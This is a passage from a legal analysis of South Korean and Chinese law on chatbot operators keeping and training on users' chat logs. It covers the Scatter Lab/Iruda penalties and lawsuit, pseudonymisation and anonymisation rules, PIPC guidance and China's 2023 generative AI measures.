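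The violation that attracted most attention was the use of the messages beyond their original purpose. The privacy policies of the two older apps listed "new service development" among the uses of the data, and Scatter Lab treated logging in as agreement. PIPC decided that users could not anticipate from those words that a chatbot would repeat their messages to strangers. The decision is relevant to the many chatbot operators whose terms mention "improving our services". It also leaves a gap, because it addresses what users agreed to, and the people they were writing to had agreed to nothing. The same problem arises under India's Act for Mohan Gupta, whose details Sunita typed.

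The penalties came to 103.3 million won (about $92,900), or roughly 15 US cents for each user whose messages the company took. They included a 55.5 million won surcharge and 47.8 million won in administrative fines.

About 300 people were joining a group lawsuit in January 2021, according to Kang's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins*. On 12 June 2025, the Seoul Eastern District Court ordered Scatter Lab to pay the plaintiffs between 100,000 and 400,000 won each (about $73 to $290), much more per person than the regulator's penalty. The company has appealed, according to Lee's (2025) *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*, and there appears to have been no ruling on the appeal. If all 600,000 users had sued and received the minimum, Scatter Lab would have owed 60 billion won, almost 600 times the regulator's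 penalty. For a Korean operator, unlike an Indian one, lawsuits are potentially a larger risk than regulatory penalties.

### The exemption for pseudonymised data

Scatter Lab also argued in court that it hadn't needed consent. Since 2020, Korean law has recognised pseudonymised data, which cannot identify a person without additional information, such as a table that links codes to names. Article 28-2 of the Act allows a company to process such data without consent for statistics, scientific research or archiving in the public interest. A company that passes the data to anyone else must leave out information that could identify a person, and the GitHub sample broke this rule.

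Pseudonymised data is still personal data. The Act excludes only anonymous data, from which nobody can identify the person even with other information, taking into account the time, cost and technology reasonably needed to do so. A chat log with numbered placeholders and a stored table of the real values is therefore pseudonymised at best.

Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* summarises the June 2025 ruling. The court rejected the arguments that the messages were sufficiently pseudonymised and that training Iruda was scientific research. The second point matters more to other operators, because a company can fix poor masking with a better detector, but no detector can bring the training under the research exemption if training a commercial chatbot isn't research.

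The company has a reasonable case for its reading. The Act's definition of scientific research includes technological development and privately funded research, and Park writes that the exemption permits pseudonymisation to develop new services. But Iruda was already on the market, and picking replies from real messages is running a service, whether or not the training counts as research. As with India's research exemption, such a broad reading would also leave little of the consent requirement. The appeal court could still accept the argument for training but reject it for the response database, which seems the most natural place to draw a line.

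Korean courts have also considered whether customers can object to pseudonymisation itself. In January 2023, five subscribers of the phone company SK Telecom won a ruling that it must stop pseudonymising their data (Kim, *Court Rules "SKT to Stop Pseudonymizing Personal Data," Subscribers Win Lawsuit*). In July 2025, the Supreme Court of Korea (2025) overturned the appeal ruling in what appears to be the same case and sent it back to the Seoul High Court. A chatbot user who wants to keep her messages out of a pseudonymised dataset can therefore no longer rely on the 2023 ruling.

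Park raised a more practical problem in 2021: finding and removing all the personal data in free text is very difficult. A company can't easily know how much masking is enough, and Park suggests that the authorities should not punish a company for missing something unless it did so intentionally or through gross negligence. PIPC partly addressed this in February 2024, when it extended its pseudonymisation guideline to text, images and sound. In the guideline, PIPC accepts that no software finds every identifier, and asks companies to keep evidence that their tool is reliable and to check the results themselves. Recall measured on a company's own Korean messages would be good evidence of reliability.

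Resident registration numbers need a particularly low detection threshold, because a Korean company may not process them, even with the person's consent, unless a law specifically permits it. An operator that stores a chat containing one has a legal problem whatever its terms of service say.

### What Korea has changed since

In August 2025, PIPC published a guide for companies that develop or use generative AI, covering projects from choosing a purpose to running the finished system. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued recommendations to rectify shortcomings in generative AI* records that PIPC issued recommendations on 4 March 2026 after discussing privacy policies with AI companies. DigitalToday reported comments at the meeting that companies would state more specifically whether they train on users' input, how long they keep it and how users can opt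 out.

PIPC then published a guide for the public in May. It answers eight questions drawn from complaints and press reports, including whether a service trains on what people type and what to watch for when entering material from work. MLex's *South Korean privacy regulator issues generative AI user-data guide* (2026) also lists the retention of deleted chats and transfers abroad among the topics. The guide points users to the settings for opting out of training and deleting chats.

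An opt-out is weaker than the explicit consent that PIPC demanded in the Iruda case, because it treats silence as agreement. The two positions may be compatible. People who type into a chatbot can perhaps expect the company to use their messages to improve that chatbot, whereas people who paid for dating advice did not expect their messages to be used as lines for Iruda. But the guide's advice to users about which settings to check doesn't make it lawful for operators to train on chats by default.

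The largest change will come from an amendment that the National Assembly passed on 20 August 2026, which will let companies develop AI with personal data that is neither pseudonymised nor anonymous. PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026) gives two conditions: that development would be difficult or substantially limited with pseudonymised or anonymous data, or that the AI is in the public interest and needs the personal data. The English text joins them with "or", but its summary mentions only development in the public interest, so a company should check the Korean statute before relying on either condition alone.

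PIPC must approve and supervise each use, and the company must disclose the use in its privacy policy. If the data includes sensitive details or identity numbers, the company must also assess the risks first and plan how to reduce them. Projects that closely resemble one already approved will get a faster review. The amendment takes effect six months after promulgation, so no earlier than late February 2027. Until now, companies that needed raw data, for example to train systems that recognise phone fraud, have relied on temporary exemptions of two to four years.

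The amendment would probably not have helped Scatter Lab, because it covers only data collected lawfully, and PIPC found that the two apps had never obtained proper consent. It would help an operator that collected its chats properly and can show that masking makes them unusable for training. Such an operator might cite the over-masking in the tests by Deußer and colleagues, though those tests measured answers to masked questions, not models trained on masked text.

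PIPC has also examined DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. In April 2025 it reported that the app had sent Korean users' prompts without their consent to Volcano Engine, a cloud company owned by TikTok's parent ByteDance. It recommended that DeepSeek have the transferred prompts deleted, and imposed no fine.

### What Chinese operators may collect and keep

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, including those run from abroad, but not to a company that only develops a model or uses it internally. Article 11 requires the operator to protect both the user's input and "usage records", such as when she used the service. The operator may not collect personal data that it doesn't need, unlawfully keep input or records that reveal who the user is, or unlawfully pass them to others.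 It must also respond promptly when people ask to see, copy, correct or delete their data.

Article 11 sets no retention period of its own, so how long operators may keep chatbot logs depends largely on what "unlawfully" means. A draft from April 2023 would also have banned operators from profiling users based on their input, but the final version dropped that ban.

An operator has to look to other statutes for what is lawful. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 allows a company to keep personal data only for the shortest time its purpose requires, unless another law sets a different period. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. These logs record network operation and security incidents, so they would include connection times and IP addresses but may not include the text of a conversation. On that reading, a Chinese shop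 could delete a customer's messages after paying her refund and keep the technical log, while an Indian shop has to keep both for a year.

The 2023 Measures give operators one clear reason to keep more records. An operator that finds someone using its service for illegal activities must act against the user, keep the relevant records and report the matter to the authorities.

### Anonymised and sensitive data in China

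Under China's Personal Information Protection Law, masking can produce either de-identified or anonymised data. De-identified data, much like pseudonymised data in Korea, cannot identify a person without additional information, and it is still personal data. Anonymised data cannot identify a specific person and cannot be restored, so the law doesn't apply to it.

Suppose a woman types 我叫王芳，住在成都，昨天查出糖尿病 ("My name is Wang Fang, I live in Chengdu, and yesterday I was diagnosed with diabetes"). A detector changes this to "My name is [NAME], I live in [PLACE], and yesterday I was diagnosed with diabetes". Many people could have written the masked sentence, but if the operator stores it under an account she registered with her phone number, the operator can still tell who wrote it. The log is then only de-identified. To anonymise it, the operator would have to cut the link to the account and delete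 the original message.

Read literally, "cannot be restored" is also stricter than Korea's test, which takes time, cost and technology into account. Almost no text would be anonymous under that reading, since someone with enough outside knowledge can recognise who an unusual story is about. Chinese regulators may well apply the wording less literally. Under either reading, a masked log is not anonymous if the detector has missed some names, because those names identify people directly.

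Data is sensitive if its leak or misuse could easily harm a person's dignity, safety or property. The law lists biometrics, religion, "specific identity", health, financial accounts, a person's movements, and all data about children under 14. An operator that relies on consent must get separate consent for sensitive data, and it also needs a specific purpose and strict protection. Wang Fang's diabetes is sensitive, and a detector that masks only her name and city leaves it in the text. Resident identity numbers are not on the list by name, but they can fall under the general definition because criminals use them for fraud. An operator can also use the birth date in the number to check whether its owner is under 14. If so, everything in the chat about that child is sensitive.

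### Training on Chinese users' chats

Under the 2023 Measures, an operator that trains on personal data must have the person's consent or another legal basis. The Personal Information Protection Law does not recognize a company's legitimate interests as a general legal basis, so an operator will usually need consent.

TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, describes how to build this into a product. A company that collects users' input for training should tell them so clearly, have a record that they authorised the use, and give them an easy way to turn the collection off, such as an option no more than four clicks from the main screen. A national standard based on this document, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It is formally voluntary, but operators have good reason to follow it because the authorities assess a public chatbot's safety before registering it.

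The off switch suggests that training is on by default, even though the authorisation record suggests that the user has to agree first. An operator can satisfy both by asking for agreement at registration and offering the switch afterwards. That agreement would still not cover a message about an illness, which needs separate consent. A company can ask every user for that consent in advance, or try to detect sensitive messages and leave them out of training. Detecting them requires a detector that recognises illness and religion, and few of the detectors described above have labels for either.

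Chatbots that imitate a human personality, as Iruda did, may face stricter rules. A draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 prohibited their operators from training on users' interaction data or sensitive data without separate consent, and required them to let users delete their chat history. An operator should work from the final text, because Chinese drafts can change substantially, as when the profiling ban was dropped in 2023. The draft would not have covered Iruda's source material, which came from conversations between people rather than chats with a bot. A Chinese regulator would have to apply general consent rules to those conversations, as PIPC did.

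Fines under China's Personal Information Protection Law can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. The authorities choose which limit to apply, so the maximum can rise with a company's turnover, unlike in India. Enforcement against chatbots has so far been mild. In May 2025, China's national cybersecurity notification centre named 35 apps that had broken personal data rules. They included Zhipu's chatbot, for collecting more data than users had authorised, and Moonshot's Kimi, for collecting data unrelated to its functions. No Chinese fine for misusing chat logs seems to be public.

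### South Korea and China compared

| Question | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| May operators keep chat logs? | Yes, while the purpose lasts. PIPC penalised Scatter Lab for keeping the data of people who had left | Yes, for the shortest time the purpose requires. Network logs must stay for at least six months |
| May they train models on them? | With clear consent. Without it, only on pseudonymised data for purposes such as research, which a court held did not cover Iruda (under appeal). From 2027, also on raw data with PIPC's approval | Usually only with consent, and with separate consent for sensitive data. Standards add an off switch |
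| Does masking take them outside the law? | Only if nobody could identify the person with reasonable time, cost and technology | Only if nobody can identify the person and the masking is irreversible |
| Who has been penalised? | Scatter Lab: 103.3 million won in 2021, and damages of up to 400,000 won per plaintiff in 2025 (under appeal) | Zhipu's and Moonshot's apps, by public naming in 2025. No known fine over chat logs |
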